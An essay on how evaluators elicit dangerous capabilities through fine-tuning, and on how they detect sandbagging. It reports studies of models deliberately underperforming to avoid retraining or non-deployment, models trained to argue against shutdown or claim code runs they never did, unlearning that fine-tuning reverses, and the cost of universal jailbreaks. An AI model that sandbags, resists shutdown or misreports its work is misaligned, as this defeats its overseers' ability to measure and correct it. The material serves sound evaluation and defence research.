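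The two accounts can disagree about a model that has unlearned something. Sampling may never produce the lost knowledge, even if a few training examples may restore it. Donoway and colleagues' measure would count that training as revealing the knowledge. Under Li and Liu's account, that depends on whether the budget includes the training, which it would for someone who downloads the weights but not for someone who can only send prompts.

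### Whether there is a line at all

A sceptic could object that revealing an ability and teaching it differ only in degree. Pretraining covers so much text that a model probably has at least some of the abilities relevant to a new task, and *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) even considers it likely to have all of them. Planning a chemical synthesis, for instance, draws on reading, arithmetic and general chemistry, and most models have some of each. Training adds the missing parts and makes the existing ones easier to use, often at the same time.

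Measurements of how much information a model needs support this objection. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use a model's weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the open model Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K from below 30% to 72.2%. The smaller SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cutoff in length between programs that use the model's ability and programs that supply their own.

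They also found that the best score they could get from Olmo3-7B was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. The extremes of revealing an ability and teaching it are therefore easy to tell apart, even though there is no sharp line between them. In the example with 500 questions, a model that needed 50 questions to reach 0.2 bits would absorb about 90 bits, and the definition doesn't settle whether that is revealing or teaching.

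For safety, how hard an ability is to reach matters more than where it came from. Donoway and colleagues similarly argue that, for the same computing power and final performance, needing less data means a lower barrier. If five examples are enough to make a model useful for building a weapon, an attacker has no reason to care whether the model already knew the material. An ability that takes months of expert work to bring out may be beyond most attackers, even if it was already in the weights.

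Bits measure only part of what this training requires. Five examples from an expert in a secret process may be harder to obtain than 50,000 public examples of software flaws. Evaluators should also estimate the expertise, data, computing power and time that the reference adversary would need. If the adversary has or can get all of these, the model is dangerous in that adversary's hands, even if the training taught the ability rather than revealed it.

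Where an ability came from still matters when someone has to decide what to do about the danger, because withholding a model achieves little if the same training would work on another one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a model's contribution as the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model, minus the length of the shortest one that does it with the model. If the difference is small, publishing the weights doesn't make the task much easier. Nobody can calculate this difference in practice. Their method gives only an upper limit on the length with the model, because a shorter program may exist, and they had no good way to estimate the length without it. Giving a weaker model the same training is a rougher but more practical check.

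An ability's origin also affects which adversaries to worry about. If fine-tuning revealed an ability the model already had, someone may find a prompt that also reveals it, so users of a hosted model may eventually gain access to it. If fine-tuning had to teach the model thousands of facts, a short prompt probably can't replace it, though pasting documents into the prompt might.

### Reinforcement learning and long tasks

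So far, excess description length applies only to supervised fine-tuning, where every example has an answer whose loss the evaluator can record. Reinforcement learning supplies only rewards. Morris and colleagues calculate that a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, whereas a worked solution contains far more information, much of it irrelevant to the task. They suggest this is why supervised training of 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K, compared to 91% with reinforcement learning. The same ability can therefore look harder to reach with one training method than with another.

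*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of tiny update as Morris and colleagues, because an update that takes few bits to describe allows a tighter guarantee about performance on new problems. The guarantee covers only the trained model, so it doesn't establish whether the model had the ability before training.

Long agent tasks cause a different problem, because an agent may be able to succeed in many ways. Two agents can break into the same network by different routes, so a high loss on one recorded route doesn't mean the agent would fail. Training on recordings of people may even make an agent worse. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants. An agent that learned to work more like a person could absorb many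 bits of information from the recordings and yet complete fewer tasks.

Recordings of experts doing week-long tasks are also expensive, and a handful would give a very uncertain estimate. Some future abilities may not respond to such training at all. Redwood Research suggests that a model might learn on the job for a month, using a skill that grew out of training on shorter tasks and that developers cannot train directly. For now, evaluators who fine-tune agents can report how the success rate rose with the number of examples, attempts and computing hours. Readers could then compare these amounts with an adversary's resources, even if nobody can tell how much of the ability was there before training.

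## Setting a fine-tuning budget and checking it with controls

The right amount of fine-tuning for a test depends on what the reference adversary could manage and how quickly the model learns, so evaluators can train the model with several fixed amounts, or doses. A dose can be measured in examples, tokens, steps or the share of the model's weights that the training may change. As a control, evaluators can repeat the same doses on a model or task that should show no ability.

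### The procedure

1. Write down what the reference adversary could use: how much training data and of what quality, how many training steps, and whether they could change all the weights or only some. This is the budget.
2. Train separate copies of the model at several doses, from a handful of examples up to the full budget, plus one dose beyond it.
3. Give a control model and a control task the same training at every dose, and spend as much effort on finding good settings for them.
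4. Test all of them on material that the training data neither contains nor implies.
5. Plot the scores against the dose and base the conclusion on the whole curve.

Evaluators can start setting the budget for an open-weight model from the four groups of users in Concordia AI and Z.AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Ordinary users don't change the weights. Skilled developers have one machine and public fine-tuning tools. Professional teams can retrain all the weights, and the best-resourced groups have expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. To represent a skilled developer, an evaluator might train only an adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the model) on a few thousand public examples. For the best-resourced group, the budget should include reinforcement learning on all the weights.

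Computing power is rarely the tightest limit. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the bottleneck, since the research datasets and tests they drew on had cost their creators over $200,000. An evaluator should therefore settle the training data before the number of steps. Training on expert-written material that the adversary could never obtain will overshoot what the adversary could achieve, however few steps it takes.

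An adversary would also search for the training settings that work best, so the evaluator should do the same at every dose. Deeb and Roger tested a defence designed to make fine-tuning harder, and it failed when they tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths. If the evaluator doesn't run the same search on the control model, a gap between the two models may only reflect better settings for one of them.

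Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model can find mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the adversary could collect 1,000 training examples. The control model is an older one of similar size. The control task is to find mistakes in equally difficult procedures from a field that the new model probably knows nothing about. All the scores are invented.

| Training examples | New model, dangerous task | Control model, dangerous task | New model, control task |
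|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| 100 | 48% | 6% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 22% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 61% | 58% |

The adversary can get the new model to score 60%, which is the score to compare with the danger threshold. The controls help explain this result. With 100 examples, the new model gained 43 points and the control model gained 2, so the training probably revealed an ability the new model already had. With 10,000 examples, all three scores are close together, so an evaluator who tested only with that many would have learned little about the new model in particular. An evaluator who tested the new model only without training would have missed the ability.

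Neither control is enough alone. The older control model may lag because it learns everything more slowly, and the control task rules this out by using the new model. But the control task may be harder than the dangerous one. The control model can help to check this, because if both tasks are equally hard for it to learn, their difficulty is probably similar.

The smallest fine-tuning dose can be a single example, which is sometimes enough to reveal an ability. For supervised training, evaluators can also report excess description length at each dose, but they still need controls to judge whether the number of bits is large or small.

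### Keeping the answers out of the training data

Deeb and Roger kept the answers out of the training data by retraining a model on some unlearned facts and testing it on other, unrelated ones. They split each set of facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth.

They gave the original model, which had not unlearned anything, the same retraining, and compared the two:

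- Recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after retraining

This comparison corrects for anything the retraining teaches about the format of the questions, but not for guessing. If the original model scores 80% on four-choice questions, a model that has lost every fact will still score about 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 31%. The rates of at least 88% that Deeb and Roger found for knowledge from pretraining are far above that.

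The design fails if a model can infer the test facts from the training facts, so they checked this with a set of invented people and random birth years. They trained a model that had never seen the set on four-fifths of it, and it scored at most 31.2% on the rest, which is close to guessing given a margin of error of up to about 5.5 points. Any evaluator who uses held-out facts should run this check, because it takes one extra training run and detects the most damaging flaw in the design.

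In 2023, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* compared small artificial models that had a hidden ability with models that never had it, using tasks such as counting how often a symbol appears in a string. Fine-tuning had usually left the original ability in place under a thin "wrapper", and a few steps of further training brought it back. These models are much simpler than a chatbot, but the experimenters knew exactly which abilities they had put in.

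Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the knowledge that two unlearning methods had supposedly removed. Unrelated data can't teach the missing facts, so the recovery is very good evidence that the model still had them.

A failure to recover the facts is weaker evidence. Deeb and Roger note that a model could hide each fact in a different place, so retraining on some facts might not expose the others. They tried to create something like this by making a model hide particular people's birthdays while still answering questions about other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. But they built that model themselves, and a more thorough method of hiding facts might withstand retraining.

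### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) defines the fine-tuning budget as the share of a model's weights that may change. The researchers look for hidden behaviours, which a model shows only in situations that an auditor may not think to test. They hypothesise that a model needs fewer adjustable weights to learn a behaviour openly if it already has that behaviour in hidden form.

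The auditor collects a few hundred examples of the behaviour and picks a random share of the trainable weights. The model then trains for 100 steps with all the other weights frozen, while another model grades its answers to new prompts every few steps. The auditor repeats this for several shares, including 100%, and calculates:

- Recovered elicitability = score after training a share of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

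In the most controlled experiment, Kane and colleagues trained five copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. In that case, for example, one copy ignored flaws in the user's reasoning and another argued against its own shutdown. Each copy had a matching control that always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks drew out the bad behaviour about equally often from the copies and the controls, so ordinary tests couldn't tell them apart. Training 5% of the weights on open examples of the behaviour distinguished the copy from its control in all five pairs.

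Three more experiments used models made by other people. For the larger models, the share is of an adapter's weights, so 5% is a far smaller fraction of the whole model.

| Model and hidden behaviour | Control | Share with a clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen3-8B copies, misbehaving when unreviewed | Copies without the behaviour | Mostly 3–10%, but 10–50% for leaving tasks unfinished |
| Seven models from the AuditBench suite, various behaviours | Qwen3-14B, from which they were made | 10–20% |
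| Gemma3-27b-it, apparent emotional distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 15–25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, claiming to have run code that it hadn't | The same model, two other behaviours | 5–10% |

The Qwen3.6 result is the most relevant to real audits, because nobody had planted the behaviour. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made the model pretend to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of all three behaviours. At a share of 5%, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the fabricated code runs and 0.00 for the other two. Training too few weights taught the model none of the behaviours and training all of them taught it all three, so neither extreme could separate the fabricated code runs from the other two.

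Another possible explanation for the zeros is that the developer trained the model hard against recommending drugs and abusing users, which would make both behaviours slow to learn whether or not the model had them in hidden form. A test on Gemma partly addresses this because its control behaviours, replying in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, were harmless. Gemma needed at least 25% of the adapter's weights to learn these as well as it did with full training, compared with 5% for distress.

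The useful share is hard to predict, though. Kane and colleagues put the share Gemma needed to express distress fully at 15–25% when they compared it with other models, well above the 5% in their comparison with other behaviours. An auditor should therefore try the whole range. This is practical for small models, since the 993 runs on the Qwen3-8B copies averaged about 18 minutes each on one chip.

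Limited-parameter fine-tuning tests for behaviours rather than dangerous abilities. Qwen3.6 could already write an angry reply or a false claim about running code, and the experiment measured how close it was to doing so. Designing a working exploit takes skill that a model may lack. Kane and colleagues also didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit or measure how often it gives false alarms and misses. They chose the AuditBench models partly because the models showed their behaviours clearly before any training, which probably made the behaviours easier to detect. The auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour to collect examples of it, and a positive result doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour.

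Evaluators who adapt the method to abilities should also change the formula, because it doesn't subtract the model's starting score. Suppose a model scores 25% on a test by guessing before fine-tuning, 30% after a small share of its weights is trained, and 90% after all of them are. Recovered elicitability is 30 ÷ 90, or 0.33, although training the small share produced only 5 of the 65 points gained, or 0.08.

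### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The best-known test of a dangerous ability with a large fine-tuning budget is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, done before the company released the model's weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary who was skilled in reinforcement learning, could collect specialised data and had millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build a similar model from scratch.

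They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. This version served as a control, since any gain beyond it had to come from something other than fewer refusals. They then trained the model on biology with a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges with a command line.

In the hacking half, Wallace and colleagues kept training and test content apart. They trained the model on 264 mostly easier challenges from public competitions and used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop. They saved the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions. Scores on these challenges rose by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, the model never succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general problems, such as giving up too soon or wasting time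 on slow commands, which hacking practice did little to fix.

Biology scores improved much more, mainly because the model stopped refusing and could browse. On one set of long written questions, the released version scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. The fine-tuned version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on that skill.

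Wallace and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. That lead deserves little weight because OpenAI had built the test and some of the training data with the same outside firm. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model roughly matched o3 and, with browsing, scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a rival open model.

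Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models, and so probably overstates how much danger gpt-oss added. The study also lacked a full control model, so readers can't tell whether the biology training revealed something particular to gpt-oss or would have improved any similar model.

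The study could also have underestimated the model's dangerous capabilities. Its training sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills, its software was simple, and it didn't put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. But Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the hacking score, and none added more than four points. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges, which is feasible when searching public code for flaws but likely to attract attention on a live network.

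According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. They added that there is no standard set of attacks and no agreed unit for the amount of fine-tuning, so results from different studies are hard to compare. Concordia AI and Z.AI, which itself publishes open-weight models, now call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing weights.

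### Models that never learned the material

The ideal control is an identical model that never had the ability, and only someone who trains models from scratch can make one. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed texts related to dangerous biology. They tested the models on relevant multiple-choice questions, excluding those that other models could answer from the options alone. Before any fine-tuning, the unfiltered model answered 43% correctly and the filtered ones about 34%, where guessing gets 25%.

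O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of specialist text. No earlier study in their comparison had gone beyond 3,000 steps, and Che and colleagues had used at most 16 to restore unlearned biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted substantially throughout the training, and for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

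Two controls make this result more convincing. A filtered model might score badly because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, so O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 questions about other subjects. Both improved by about two points, so the gap remained. They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles. This didn't improve the filtered models' biology knowledge, but it quickly undid a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The circuit-broken model therefore still had the knowledge that the filtered models apparently lacked.

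The gap is only about nine points because even the unfiltered model was weak, and filtering may work differently in a model that knows much more. The fine-tuning budget was also modest, at about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost under $200 at $5 per chip-hour. The filtered models could still answer questions well when the prompt included the relevant text. None of the safeguards, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with relevant text in the prompt, so an evaluator should test that combination as well as fine-tuning alone.

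Few evaluators could repeat the pretraining, which O'Brien and colleagues ran under a $476,000 computing contract. But the finished models are public, so evaluators could use them to check their own methods. A sound procedure should find the knowledge in the unfiltered and circuit-broken models with little fine-tuning, and find much less in the filtered ones. Running the procedure on all these models would give a rough estimate of its error rates, which studies of new methods usually lack.

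Two studies from 2026 measure resistance by how many tokens of training a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one, using ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo this filtering as to undo a common unlearning method. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical documents and also, at regular intervals during pretraining, trained the model to get worse at predicting some of those documents. This model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone.

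Even after the twentyfold increase, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model had read in pretraining. The figure for filtering alone is thousands of times smaller than the amount of fine-tuning data that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted. The models and subjects differ, but much of the discrepancy probably comes from how each study defines recovery. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, whereas answering questions requires particular facts. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the suppressed model was still worse than the filtered one at answering medical questions well after it had matched the unfiltered one at predicting papers. Evaluators should therefore measure recovery on the task that the adversary cares about.

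Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a quick edit to some of a model's weights that leaves its outputs identical but makes fine-tuning less effective. After this edit, a model trained on unfiltered data relearned more slowly than one trained on filtered data. A developer could use the same edit to make a dose curve suggest that a model lacks knowledge it still has. Evaluators can guard against this by trying several training methods, and by fine-tuning on unrelated text or held-out facts to see whether the knowledge comes back at all.

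## When the model may be holding back

The stopping rule above assumes that a model's score rises when evaluators work harder, so a flat score suggests they have found most of what it can do. But a model that is sandbagging, or performing below its true ability in a test, can keep scoring the same whatever prompts, tools and token limits the evaluators try, and a new team using the same methods would get the same result. Evaluators who suspect sandbagging usually need to train the model, because testing it for longer may reveal nothing new.

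Developers can cause sandbagging by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, mention shallow unlearning, which hides dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, and training against refusals, which may leave a model that gives poor answers where it used to decline. A dishonest developer could also cause sandbagging deliberately, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. And a model might underperform because of its own goals, for example if it has worked out that a high score would lead to retraining.

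The early evidence for that last possibility comes from artificial situations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might be dangerous, and it did. In another, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the questions right. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The first experiment mostly shows that models follow instructions. The second is more worrying because nobody told the model to fail, although the researchers supplied both the goal and the reason to underperform.

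Sandbagging is also hard to study in ordinary models because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, researchers measure it against a model's true ability, which they may not know. They get around this by building models whose true ability they know.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well if the prompt contains a password and badly if it doesn't. The experimenters can use the password to measure what the model can do, then check whether an elicitation method reaches the same score without it.

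On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, it took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

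When the demonstrations came from a weaker model that was often wrong, scores on several tasks stayed well below the tested model's true ability, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) added models with a tougher lock based on circuit breaking. In these models, only fine-tuning restored a hidden coding ability, while prompting and steering failed.

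*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) re-tested these two kinds of model, using a base version of the open model Mistral and a version trained to follow instructions. The results were less clear-cut. The table shows accuracy after each treatment.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
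|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five correct examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |

Prompting beat fine-tuning on both password-locked models. On the circuit-broken base model, one kind of prompt did more than twice as well as the other.

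The small amount of training may explain why fine-tuning did so badly. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main comparison of methods, compared with the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions. Such small training sets also gave erratic results. In one experiment, the researchers instructed the model Qwen3-32B to underperform on school science questions and then fine-tuned it on four correct answers. Its accuracy averaged 77% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points. When they fine-tuned it on 16 correct answers, its accuracy averaged 92%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. An evaluator who trained the model once on four examples could easily have concluded that it knew little science.

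Very low scores can reveal sandbagging without training the model. When Niyigaba and colleagues told another model, Mistral-24B, to underperform on the same science questions and put five correct examples in the prompt, it scored 6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. If the model is giving valid answers, it must be able to identify many of the right ones to avoid them this often. A model that sandbagged more carefully would keep its score above 25%.

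Evaluators with white-box access can also look for parts of the model that behave differently when it sandbags. Niyigaba and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and switched off those whose links to related heads weakened most when the model was told to underperform. This raised Mistral-24B's MMLU score from 24% to 53%, while switching off random heads left it at 22%. The method needs a sample of the model's honest behaviour for comparison. For the locked models, they used prompted answers instead, which helps only if prompting already recovers some of the ability.

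### The auditing game

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether evaluators could find out for themselves. In their auditing game, published in December 2025, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

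The tests were reasoning puzzles, coding, hacking challenges, GPQA Diamond (a set of hard science questions) and tic-tac-toe. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 points higher on one of them when given its password. A benign model could score no more than 5 points below the model the red team had made it from. The red team could also add harmless behaviors to any model, such as switching languages while reasoning. For comparison, the blue team had a small model it knew was benign.

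The blue team had 160 person-hours without training the models, then 80 with training. It then estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a benign one.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
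| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (correct) |
| Maple | Benign | 91% (wrong) | 49% (correct) |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% (correct) | 49% (wrong) |
| Yew | Benign | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

Without training, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly, and its report recommended deploying only Cedar. With training, it classified two correctly. The team's percentage estimates are probably exaggerated because the rules rewarded confident verdicts, but the final ones still show how little it could tell, since Maple and Oak both ended at 49% although only Oak was sandbagging.

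Reading transcripts led the blue team to suspect models that were not sandbagging. An AI agent that analysed Baobab's answers treated its score of 49.9% on GPQA Diamond as a possible sign of careful calibration. Yew was a copy of the small comparison model, padded to look larger, and the blue team concluded that it was almost certainly sandbagging because it performed worse than they expected for its apparent size.

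The team also tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Benign models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Probes trained to recognise deception were more useful and flagged Cedar on many tests. But they also flagged Baobab's harmless behaviour, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict on Cedar.

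Once the blue team could train the models, it fine-tuned them on a stronger model's correct solution to one problem from a test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, each time to above the level that its password unlocked. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking challenges, so it didn't detect that Oak was sandbagging. After the game, the researchers gave Oak one hacking demonstration, and its score rose by about 35 points. One correct demonstration per test was enough to bring out the full hidden ability of both sandbagging models, though everyone knew what to look for by the time Oak's result came in.

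Other kinds of training did much less. Training the models to comply with harmful requests raised none of their scores and lowered many. Earlier studies had more success with this kind of training, often using data closer to the tests. A helpful-only model therefore protects an evaluator against refusals but not necessarily against sandbagging.

Training on a different test worked only for Cedar. A single science demonstration raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Oak gained 7 points on some reasoning puzzles after training on one of them, but none on hacking. If a model might be sandbagging on only one test, the demonstration has to come from that test.

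### How the same training overshoots

The benign models also improved. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on GPQA Diamond by 10 points, so the blue team kept suspecting it. The small comparison model gained 10 points on a group of reasoning puzzles.

Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game. A single example is usually too little to teach a skill, but the opponent always plays the same way, so a model can succeed every time by repeating the demonstrated moves. An opponent that varied its moves would have made the test more informative.

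Oak's result is harder to interpret. The password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, while the demonstration raised it by about 35, so about 22 points of the gain had nothing to do with the sandbagging the red team had built in. Part of this may be ordinary under-elicitation. The red team's training may also have damaged the model in a way the password couldn't undo, since Oak scored 8 points below the original model on some reasoning puzzles even when unlocked. Or the demonstration may have taught Oak better habits for using the tools.

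The blue team's way of choosing the final model would also inflate such gains. The team trained the model for many passes over the demonstration and kept the version that improved most on the test, which favours versions that scored well by chance. A separate test set, as in METR's procedure, would avoid this.

The relevant figure depends on the reference adversary. Someone who can fine-tune Oak could get the 35-point gain with one good example. For someone who can only send prompts, 13 points is a better guide, because the password shows that at least one prompt can produce that gain.

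### Removing sandbagging or detecting it

An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is can train every model on a correct demonstration without first deciding which ones are sandbagging. If a benign model also gains 10 points, the estimate may be somewhat too high, but the only downside is extra caution. This is acceptable unless the training pushes nearly every model to the top score, as it did at tic-tac-toe.

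The same 10 points matter much more for detection, because they can lead to a false accusation. If the blue team had flagged every model that gained at least 10 points from one demonstration, it would have caught Oak on hacking, but also flagged Baobab on science and the comparison model on reasoning. A threshold of 15 points would have caught Oak without flagging the other two results. But it could have missed a milder case, since the game counted a model as sandbagging if it hid as little as 10 points.

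False alarms matter even more if sandbagging is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 100 sandbags, and a test catches it but also flags a tenth of the benign models. The test would flag about eleven models, ten of them benign. In the game, two models in five were sandbagging, which made the blue team's job easier than it would be if only one in 100 were.

Detecting sandbagging is still useful after training has removed it from a test. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, which correcting the score would not fix. A sensible compromise is to base the safety decision on the score after training and to investigate if training raised the score by a large amount. Control models can show how large an increase is normal, if they respond to the training in much the same way as the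 model under test.

### Choosing the strength of the test

For tasks with long answers, these results support training on a few excellent demonstrations from the test itself, with several runs in case one fails by chance. Multiple-choice tests may need hundreds of examples. That many examples are also enough to teach a model new material, so these tests need the held-out facts described above.

A single demonstration may not be enough for a model that sandbags of its own accord. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. The game had only one blue team and ten models, including five simpler ones from a trial round, which is too few to give a reliable detection rate. Both sandbagging models in the main round were also made from the same model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

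The models that the red team trained to sandbag may also have been unusually hard to catch. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, argue that a real sandbagging model would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, and evaluators might see this in its chain of thought. The red team's models didn't need to reason about this because their training had already determined it. In the trial round, one model made obviously intentional mistakes, and the blue team caught it easily. But a model that understood what it was doing might adapt to the evaluators' methods.

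All the tests in the game had answers that a computer or an expert could check. Many dangerous tasks, such as planning a research programme, have no perfect solution to train on. Evaluators who can recognise good work could use reinforcement learning instead, but it only strengthens successes the model already produces. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model's attempts were very poor. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since trained models that keep underperforming on chosen tasks throughout reinforcement learning, though supervised training on correct examples quickly restored the ability.

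Outside evaluators often can't train the model. A low score is then evidence of inability only if the model wasn't holding back, and the evaluators should state that assumption next to the score in their reports.

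## Red-team exercises and test questions where success is certain

Evaluators can overshoot even without training a model. They can attack a product's safeguards until something works, or use test questions that nearly every strong model now gets right. In both cases, they could have predicted the positive result before they began, so by the likelihood-ratio argument above, it provides almost no evidence about the model.

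### Every system breaks eventually

Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of testing. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system they attacked.

If experts can break every system, their success doesn't help anyone choose between two products or decide whether a safeguard is worth having. The time they needed is more useful. An expert got past one system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. Doing the same on another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

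Part of that difference depends on what others had already published. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour attack required the experts to find a new one. If someone published the new weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes, at least until the developer fixed it. Evaluators should therefore report the time to find a weakness separately from the time to reuse it.

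The same product can be much harder to break on one subject than on another. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his red team at the institute needed 5 hours to break safeguards against biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. In 2026 the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This may mean that strong protection has spread beyond biology, but it is one result on a different model.

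More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to how much work the developer put into them. A red-team result therefore applies to the product and safeguards that were tested, and can go out of date when the developer changes either.

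### Measuring the effort

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures effort in dollars. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain, and $24 was enough for hacking alone. A universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

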